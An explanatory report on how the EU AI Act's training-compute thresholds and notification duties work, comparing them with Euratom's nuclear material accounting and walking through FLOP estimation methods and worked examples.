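# EU AI Act compute notifications as a possible start of regional compute accounting

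## What is compute accounting, and what does a regional safeguards system do?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers the large models behind products such as chatbots. A company that trains a model for the European market using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, because the law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. Compute accounting is a broader idea, in which an authority would keep verified records of who holds AI computing capacity and what they do with large amounts of it. The Commission already runs a system of this kind for uranium and plutonium under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, using declarations, ledgers, measurements and inspectors. The AI Act has some of these parts but lacks others, most importantly inspection.

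### Training runs and the AI Act

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this cycle across a huge body of text, usually on a cluster of thousands of chips and often for weeks or months.

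Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and each step is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any mathematical operation or assignment on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store approximations of real numbers. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look alike.

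Training is so repetitive that a developer can work out the total without logging every step. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an article on a trade news site, describes two routes in the Commission's guidance: track how hard the chips worked, or calculate from the model's architecture how many operations the training needed. Take the hardware route with invented round numbers. A cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and they run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 per cent of peak:

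10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

That run is just above the legal threshold. The calculation doesn't depend on what the model learned, so a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. This is much of why compute appeals to regulators. But compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

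The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations. Its duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or prototyping before any release. The duties therefore arise from supplying a model to the EU market, and owning a large number of chips does not by itself create any duty to the Commission under this chapter.

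The AI Office is responsible for supervision. Legally, the Office is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to it in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore receives both the notifications about AI models and Europe's uranium accounts, though different departments handle them.

Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. From that day the Commission could also place a particular model in the systemic-risk class, but it acknowledged in its guidelines for providers that it could take no enforcement action for another year (European Commission, 2025). Its enforcement powers, which range from requesting information to imposing fines, started on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office gathered information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and it still prefers to start with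 such talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed several of the Act's deadlines, chiefly those for high-risk uses such as recruitment software. It did not change the start dates for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendments, still gives August 2025 for the duties and August 2026 for enforcement. By early December 2026, the rules for these models had therefore been enforceable for four months.

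### From counting operations to keeping accounts

"Compute accounting" has more than one meaning. CSET uses it for bookkeeping. Companies log their use of computing in incompatible ways, sometimes even between divisions of one firm, and CSET wants standards bodies to write an equivalent of the generally accepted accounting principles that let an outsider compare companies' financial records. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) apply the term to legal thresholds. They worry that ambiguity about what to include gives developers a loophole, and they offer seven principles for a counting standard that would be hard to game, would not penalise developers for work that reduces risk, and would give the same answer across companies and jurisdictions.

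Both proposals concern how much compute a model or company has used. A nuclear-style account also covers who has computing capacity, where it is, and whether the declared uses explain all of it.

That idea was in print by February 2018, when researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and several other institutions published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report raised the monitoring of computing hardware as one way to predict or prevent misuse of AI, and cited the monitoring of fissile materials and chemical plants as precedent. The report's case for a public or semi-public database of the world's computing resources was that it would show who was likely to have strong offensive and defensive capabilities, and that it would have to exist before anyone could enforce limits on how people use hardware. The report took the idea no further than a list of research questions.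 These included whether to count video game consoles, which made up a large share of the world's computing power but played little part in AI, and whether publishing the figures might encourage a wasteful race to own the most computing power.

Cullen (2022), in the online forum post *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, set out the scheme as a form of accounting. Each regulated chip would have its own number, and owners would declare their holdings to a regulator in real time, with penalties for transfers that nobody declared or authorised. Cullen asked readers for precedents and listed fissile material first, ahead of firearms, cars and real estate. About six months later, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketched how this might work at an advanced chip factory: accountancy reports on chips and chip-making machines, checks of the plant against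 its declared design, inspections for tampering and undeclared equipment, and continuous monitoring of what passes through the perimeter. Baker labelled the sketch a hypothetical implementation, not a policy suggestion.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains the comparison with nuclear material by likening AI training to uranium enrichment, since each is a lengthy, difficult and expensive process that outsiders might be able to monitor. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also points out that a handful of companies, often just one, dominate each of several key steps in making advanced chips, so a registry could start with very few factories.

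Proponents of the comparison with nuclear safeguards concede that it has limits. Much nuclear tracking relies on inspectors matching the radiation from uranium and plutonium to a precise composition, but chips have no such signature. The release of a model's weights also has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a chip registry as the counterpart of nuclear material accountancy and power monitoring as the counterpart of environmental sampling, but it also notes that anyone with access to the weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that govern fissile material.

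Compute accounting also faces a difficulty in choosing what to count. An auditor can balance an account between two stocktakes only if the things counted still exist at the second one. Nuclear safeguards track material that persists, and almost every step of their procedures depends on this. Cullen's scheme would count chips, which also persist. The AI Act instead counts FLOP, and each FLOP is an event that is over once the computer has performed it.

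### One fuel plant under Euratom safeguards

Safeguards are the declarations, records, measurements and inspections that check whether nuclear material has stayed in its declared use. The legal basis is Articles 77 to 85 of the Euratom Treaty, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that ores and source materials (broadly, natural uranium and thorium) and special fissile materials (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium) "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". This makes the check a form of accounting, in which the Commission compares the material's actual use with its declared use. Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate according to what that use is. Material is exempt while it is being processed for defence needs, and afterwards while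 it is held in a military establishment.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). It replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), though much of the older literature still cites the earlier regulation. The old reporting forms stay in use until October 2028.

A company that decides to build a plant for turning enriched uranium into power reactor fuel must send the Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options, so that inspectors can ask for changes while the plant is still being designed. By the time it applies for a construction licence, it must have reported what it knows about the plant's owner, location, purpose and capacity. The full declaration of the plant's "basic technical characteristics" is due at least 200 days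 before the first uranium arrives. Each kind of installation has its own questionnaire. The reactor questionnaire has 59 items, including the routes that fuel takes through the building, the accuracy of each measuring instrument, and the places where inspectors could install seals, cameras and lasers. If the plant belongs to a foreign company, its local management is responsible for meeting all these requirements.

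The Commission responds with a decision specific to this plant. The decision divides the site into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can determine every transfer in or out and measure the stock when necessary. It also sets the measurement points, the stocktaking timetable, the surveillance arrangements and a list of essential equipment.

When uranium arrives from outside the EU, the operator must give notice at least five working days before unpacking it if the consignment exceeds one "effective kilogram". This unit weights material by its strategic value. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne at 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, comes to 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 90 per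 cent comes to 810. The accounts are kept in grams, but effective kilograms determine how strict the rules are, with lighter duties for holders of small amounts.

From the moment it holds any material, the operator must keep records that can show the book stock at any time. The measurements behind them must meet current international standards or match them in quality, and the operator must keep the records for at least five years after the material has left. Within 15 days of the end of each month, the operator reports all stock changes to the Commission, even if there were none. If the uranium came from another European plant, that plant also reports the transfer. If the sender records 2,000 kilograms and the recipient weighs 1,996, the Commission can see the gap, called the shipper/receiver difference, because both plants report to it.

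Once every calendar year, and never more than 14 months apart, the operator counts and measures everything. The Commission gets the programme at least 40 days beforehand and the results within 30 days afterwards. Now the operator can close the balance:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. For example, if the plant began the period with 20,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, received 100,000 and shipped 95,000, including measured waste, the book inventory is 25,000 kilograms. If the stocktake total is 24,988 kilograms, 12 kilograms are unaccounted for.

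A gap of zero would be more suspicious than a gap of 12 kilograms, since scales drift and powder clings to the inside of pipes. The gap has to be judged against measurement error, so the operating records must include estimates of random and systematic error. If those errors could plausibly add up to 40 kilograms in either direction, a gap of 12 kilograms is unremarkable, but one of 200 is not. The operator must investigate discrepancies, and if it has reason to think that material has gone missing, it must send the Commission a special report without waiting for the next stocktake. Separate balances for each category, such as uranium below and above 20 per cent enrichment, prevent a surplus of one kind from hiding a shortage of another.

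The arithmetic alone does not stop a dishonest operator. Somebody who removed 500 kilograms could still make the balance close by inventing a shipment of that size or overstating the closing stock. But the recipient's books can expose an invented shipment, and an independent measurement can expose an overstated stock. A slow theft that stays within the measurement error is harder to catch, so the system depends on seals, cameras and visits to detect it.

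Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty is the legal basis for the visits. The Commission consults a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all of that inspector's later assignments there. Inspectors who show their credentials have access "at all times" to all places, all data and all people who deal with the material or equipment, to the extent that safeguards require. The state may send officials along, but they may not slow the inspectors down. If a plant refuses entry, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must rule within three days. Where delay would be dangerous, the Commission can itself order the inspection and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

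Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions of increasing severity for a breach. It can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial or technical assistance, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The Commission and the member state choose the administrator together. Article 83 does not provide for fines. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

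All of this covers only declared material, so a secret plant that declared no stock and filed no monthly reports would not show up as a gap in anyone's balance. To detect such plants, the regional system relies on an international one. The 26 EU states without nuclear weapons, together with the Euratom Community, have had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, since 1977 or since they joined; France has its own. Under an additional protocol that has applied since 2004, Europe's nuclear sites outside France file yearly descriptions that include buildings with no nuclear material in them, and the Commission may pass what it collects to the IAEA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists environmental sampling and satellite imagery among the IAEA's own methods, neither of which depends on an operator's honesty.

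### The parts of an accounting system

In the plant example, the safeguards system performs nine functions. Each has a counterpart for AI compute, and together they provide a standard for assessing the AI Act.

| Function | Under Euratom safeguards | The matching question for AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Grams, by element and category | Does the ledger hold chips, hours of chip time or FLOP? |
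| Register of facilities | Technical characteristics, 200 days before the first material | Which data centres could host a very large training run, and who operates them? |
| Opening inventory | Stock on the day the accounts begin | How much capacity exists at the start? |
| Reports of changes | Monthly, with advance notice of larger cross-border transfers | Who reports new capacity and large runs, and how soon? |
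| Independent measurement | Inspectors verify the records; seals and cameras cover the gaps between visits | Can anyone other than the developer check the figure? |
| Physical access | All relevant places, data and people, at all times | May an official enter the data centre? |
| Check for undeclared activity | Site descriptions, IAEA sampling and imagery | What would expose a run that nobody notified? |
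| Published conclusion | The Commission must satisfy itself that no material has been diverted | Does the public learn whether the accounts hold? |
| Sanctions | Four steps, up to removal of the material | What follows a false or missing report? |

The published conclusion has the weakest legal basis of the items on the list. Article 77 requires the Commission to reach a conclusion, but nothing in Articles 77 to 85 requires it to publish one. The Commission does so as a matter of practice. The published conclusion is still on the list because other governments and competing companies cannot rely on accounts if they never learn the result.

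The opening inventory is a larger task for an industry that already exists than for the fuel plant, which starts empty. Under Euratom's rules, when a country joins the EU, each operator there has 30 days, unless it agrees another timetable, to declare the technical characteristics of its installation. Within the same 30 days, it must submit an opening book inventory of all the nuclear material it holds, including material it had previously written down as retained waste or the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. AI compute would enter an accounting system the same way, with the machines already installed and running.

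## What must a developer count, and how precisely?

The size of a training run depends on the rules for which operations to count. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The article gives little guidance on what to count, since it doesn't define training or explain what makes the amount cumulative.

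Recital 111 fills part of the gap by extending the total to all activities and methods intended to improve the model before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the long first run on general material), synthetic data generation (having a model write training material) and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour). Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

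The rules for counting compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who counts differently should expect the Commission to challenge its method.

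The guidelines do not appear to have been revised as of July 2026. In spring 2026 the Commission's download page still offered only the 2025 text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the 2025 criterion, so the dates look like errors. Its summary of that month's amending law mentions no change to the thresholds. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified parts of a law. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

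### The thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, appears only in the guidelines, and the Commission uses it to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. The criterion includes language because a model that can generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

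The 10^23 FLOP threshold is based on recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. To convert this into FLOP, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models, which it did not name, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Its estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The April 2025 consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, and didn't represent what the Act was meant to cover. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure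 if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

This criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a smaller model that is competent at many tasks may be. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is firmer because it is in the Act itself, and a developer who disputes the presumption for a particular model has to produce the evidence.

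The two thresholds also measure different quantities. Under the guidelines, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts towards the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, while all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities counts towards the higher threshold of 10^25. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP for updates and another 3 × 10^22 for generating private training text. The model stays under the lower threshold because only the updates count towards it, but both amounts count towards the higher one. A single model therefore has two totals, and a declared figure is hard to interpret unless the developer states which one it is.

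### Changing somebody else's model

Many companies modify a model that another company has trained. The Commission generally regards such a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, so the company must notify the Commission even if the modification took well under 10^25 FLOP.

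If the company doesn't know the original model's total compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original was a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it wasn't.

The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. A fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. In 2025 the Commission accepted that few modifications would reach a third, and its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models. Companies that do cross it have to document only the modification, although the extra duties for systemic-risk models also apply to them.

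None of this applies to the original developer. Anything it does to its own model after the large pre-training run starts counts as work on the same model, and the compute adds to the same total. This goes further than recital 111, which refers to methods used before deployment, because the Commission expects developers to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its developer later used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it.

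The one-third rule leaves a gap when a model is modified in stages. If a company adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, it has added half the original compute, so it becomes a provider. Its model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the compute behind inherited weights counts (as explained below). If two companies in succession each add 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the final model has had the same amount of training. But the first company has added a quarter and the second a fifth, so neither is a provider under the indicative criterion.

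### What goes into the total

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities towards the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission gave examples of what to include and exclude rather than a complete list, because training methods change too fast. The table applies these examples to an invented project.

| Work | Compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Does it count? | The Commission's reason |
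|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | Yes | It updates the parameters |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 | Yes | It updates the parameters |
| Writing private synthetic text, most of it then discarded | 1.3 | Yes, including the discards | The developer needed the whole batch to select the best |
| Writing synthetic text that is open to the public | 0.5 | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public text |
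| Evaluations and safety tests | 0.2 | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | 3.0 | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | 40.0 | No | None given |
| Training a reward model | 0.1 | No | None given |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | 1.5 | No | None given |

The counted items come to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, and without the private synthetic text the project would have stayed below it. But the developer's chips performed 5.55 × 10^25 operations in total, more than five times the declared figure. Even an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and their utilization could not derive the declared figure without the developer's own breakdown. This seriously complicates compute accounting, because the declared figure need not match the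 capacity of the hardware.

Three of the exclusions involve teacher models, reward models and recalculation. A teacher model is one whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. The compute used to train the teacher is excluded, but if the teacher then writes private text for the smaller model to train on, the compute used to write that text still counts. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training. Recalculation saves memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again when they are needed, which adds operations but doesn't change the finished model.

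*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a possible reason for leaving out teachers and reward models. It points out that nobody has a reliable way to convert compute spent on these helper models into an improvement in the main one. A helper may also belong to another company that rents out access and keeps the model's training compute secret.

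The rules are hardest to apply to synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used for all 100 counts. If it tries out a method of generating data, decides that the method has failed and throws away the results, none of that compute counts. These cases are clear, but a developer that discards nearly everything from a disappointing batch could describe it as either one. A developer could also subtract the compute used to generate a dataset from its total by publishing the dataset, even though the model would learn just as much from it.

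Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In this example from Erben and colleagues, producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it would not be a general-purpose model, but language models now learn partly in a similar way, by producing many attempts at a problem and training on the scores. Erben and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's total compute on this later stage of training, a shift they say they would not have expected a year earlier.

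They would have used a different test. Compute would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games would count, since the games were tailored to the program's level at that moment. Compute used to generate synthetic text that any developer could reuse would not, and they would treat such text like any other dataset, public or private. They also worry about an artificial distinction between companies that generate data and companies that buy it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, which left the Commission little room to adopt their view on that point.

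If a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, the Commission wants the total to include the compute behind all of those weights. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, merged into one, would count as 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, giving 10^25, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by attaching many slightly smaller models to one large one. The Commission's rule prevents this but overstates what some merged models can do.

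### Estimating from the chips

After deciding what compute to include, the developer must estimate the amount. It should make a first estimate before the large run begins, so some of the inputs will be forecasts. It may use any method, and the guidelines describe two.

The hardware method is a general form of the calculation for the 10,000-chip cluster in the previous section:

C = N × L × H × U

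C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

Take 4,000 chips that run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. Each has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second (9.89 × 10^14), the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. Then:

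C = 4,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to know in advance. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, which for this cluster would mean 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The run crosses the legal threshold at about 32.5 per cent utilisation. The Commission assumed 50 per cent in its two hardware examples.

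Peak speed depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This seems reasonable, since Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than a 16-bit model that used the same total FLOP. But the developer must set H to the peak speed for the precision it used. If the 4,000 chips switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, they could finish the run in about 45 days, and a developer who still entered the 16-bit speed would get half the true total.

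### Estimating from the model

The second method counts the operations that the model's design requires, regardless of the chips. Software breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token.

The work on each token has two stages. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. It multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which is 2 operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much work, because the software has to calculate a correction for the parameter itself (2 operations) and also pass the error back to the previous layer of the model (another 2). The total is 6 operations per parameter for each token, so with P parameters and D training tokens:

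C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs:

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Model size and the amount of training data matter equally, as the European Commission's examples show. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold for general-purpose models. A model with 600 million parameters comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Repeated data counts each time it is used. Another example model was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission entered 10 trillion tokens.

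The derivation also shows why discarded synthetic text matters. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. But if a model generates 100 samples and is trained on 10 of them, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60.

The formula has to be adjusted for some designs. A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and Erben and colleagues advise counting just the active ones. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for any one token, P is 100 billion. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. This omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did about 5 per cent of its training on very long texts, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a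 detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of roughly 6 per cent.

In the worked case the two methods agree to within 3 per cent, partly because the numbers were chosen to match. Real estimates can also agree because both use the same inputs. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the tokens a cluster processes per second divided by the most it could process in theory. Here, 20 trillion tokens in 90 days is about 2.57 million tokens per second. At 6 × 10^11 operations each, that is 1.54 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 39 per cent of the cluster's peak of 3.96 × 10^18. Putting 39 per cent into the hardware formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 because the parameters, tokens and factor of 6 were used to calculate that percentage. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if utilisation comes from another source, such as the chips' activity records. Those records would include recalculation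 and any other excluded work done on the same machines, which the developer would then have to subtract.

That subtraction can be difficult because, according to Erben and colleagues, current tools can't separate the utilisation of two jobs that share a chip. For this reason, they advised against excluding particular techniques from the definition. They preferred the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a company's designs and data. The Commission's list of exclusions makes that method harder to apply.

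### The 30 per cent margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Developers must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

In the worked case, a report of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is accurate enough if the true amount is between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. A developer whose run really took 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore estimate 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith, stay within the margin, and conclude that it had nothing to notify. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves it similarly unclear whether the run crossed the threshold. An honest underestimate wouldn't change the model's legal status, because Article 51(2) depends on the computation actually used, but it would delay anyone noticing that the model had crossed the threshold.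 The guidelines tell a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute.

The margin hardly matters for a model well above the threshold. If a developer reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure is at least 3.5 × 10^25, which is still well above it. The fuel plant in the previous section used its error estimate to judge whether the gap between the book stock and the measured stock was suspicious. A compute declaration can't be checked that way because it contains only one figure.

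Whether a developer can realistically estimate compute to within 30 per cent depends on how good its records are. Erben and colleagues compared hardware and architecture estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed and differed by a factor of 2 at most, even when outsiders had to guess some of the inputs. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 2 cannot both be within the Commission's margin. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.6 × 10^25, the true value can be at most 1.04 × 10^25 for the first to be within the margin, and must be at least 1.12 × 10^25 for the second. A developer with complete logs should do better than an outsider working from publications.

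Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product, to decide whether a model is over the threshold. For the pair above, the mean would be about 1.13 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Under the guidelines, the developer can choose one method and need not calculate the other.

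## When must the Commission be told, and what does it learn?

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or it becomes known that it will. The amending law of July 2026 did not change Article 52's deadline.

### From estimate to notification

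The Commission gets most of its warning because the notification deadline also runs from when the developer knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The 90-day run on 4,000 chips from the previous section uses about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and, at a steady pace, passes 10^25 on day 75. If the deadline ran only from that day, the developer could wait until day 89, one day before the run ended, to notify the Commission. Because the developer knows in advance that the run will pass 10^25, the notification is due at around the time the run starts.

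Recital 112, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, gives the lawmakers' reasoning. Training a large model takes a lot of planning, including allocating compute in advance, so the developer can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office see which models are coming to market and lets the developer start talking to the Office sooner. This matters most for models that developers plan to release openly, since compliance may be harder to secure after release.

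Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate its total training compute before the large pre-training run starts and, if the estimate meets the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks of making it. If a developer finishes its estimate on 1 March and starts training on 15 March, the notification is due by the day the run starts. If it finishes the estimate on 14 March instead, the notification isn't due until 28 March, 13 days into the run. The guidelines don't fix how long before the run the estimate should be made, but a developer would struggle to defend the later date, because nobody reserves 4,000 chips for three months without some idea of the total.

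Under the guidelines, a provider may have to notify the Commission if it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, though the Commission gives no probability. The procedure, however, depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the threshold, so the two tests can conflict. A developer whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a possible error of 30 per cent either way, has a fair chance of crossing the threshold, but under the procedure it only has to keep monitoring. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, recommended a clear standard for "reasonable certainty", which the guidelines don't include.

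A developer whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the compute it has used and expects to use. Suppose it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decides in the sixth week to add enough data to bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks for notifying the Commission start with that decision, even if the run won't pass the threshold for another month. The same applies if the developer of a model already on the market schedules a large new round of training.

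Providers notify the AI Office through EU SEND, a Commission platform for confidential documents. They must use it, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which is separate from the similarly titled guidelines.

### What the notification contains

Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets or will meet the threshold. In particular, the European Commission specifies the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider reached the estimate, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

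For the 90-day run, the figure would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second digit means little, since the guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent. Rounding can also hide a small excess over the threshold. The 10,000-chip run in the first section came to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer would report 1.0 × 10^25, the same as the threshold.

The guidelines do not list the number or type of chips, the data centre, the cloud supplier or the dates of the run. A notification may still reveal some of this, depending on how the compute was estimated. A proper description of a hardware-based estimate would probably disclose the number of chips and the running time. An estimate based on the model's design needs neither, so the Commission would learn nothing about the machines from it. Neither method uses a location, so an official who wanted to connect the figure to a particular building would have to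 ask separately.

The AI Office may want more than the two items, since the words "in particular" leave the list open. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* mentions practical guidance for companies that need to notify and gives a contact address.

### Six points at which a developer might know

When a developer must notify the Commission under Article 52 depends on when it knows its model will cross the threshold, and outsiders can see little of how companies plan training runs. Erben and colleagues therefore divided model development into six "knowledge points" and considered each as a possible trigger for notification.

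| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate model size, the most compute it could have | Very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, a preliminary plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Results of small trial runs, a tested architecture | The method may still change |
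| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed to the run | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention |
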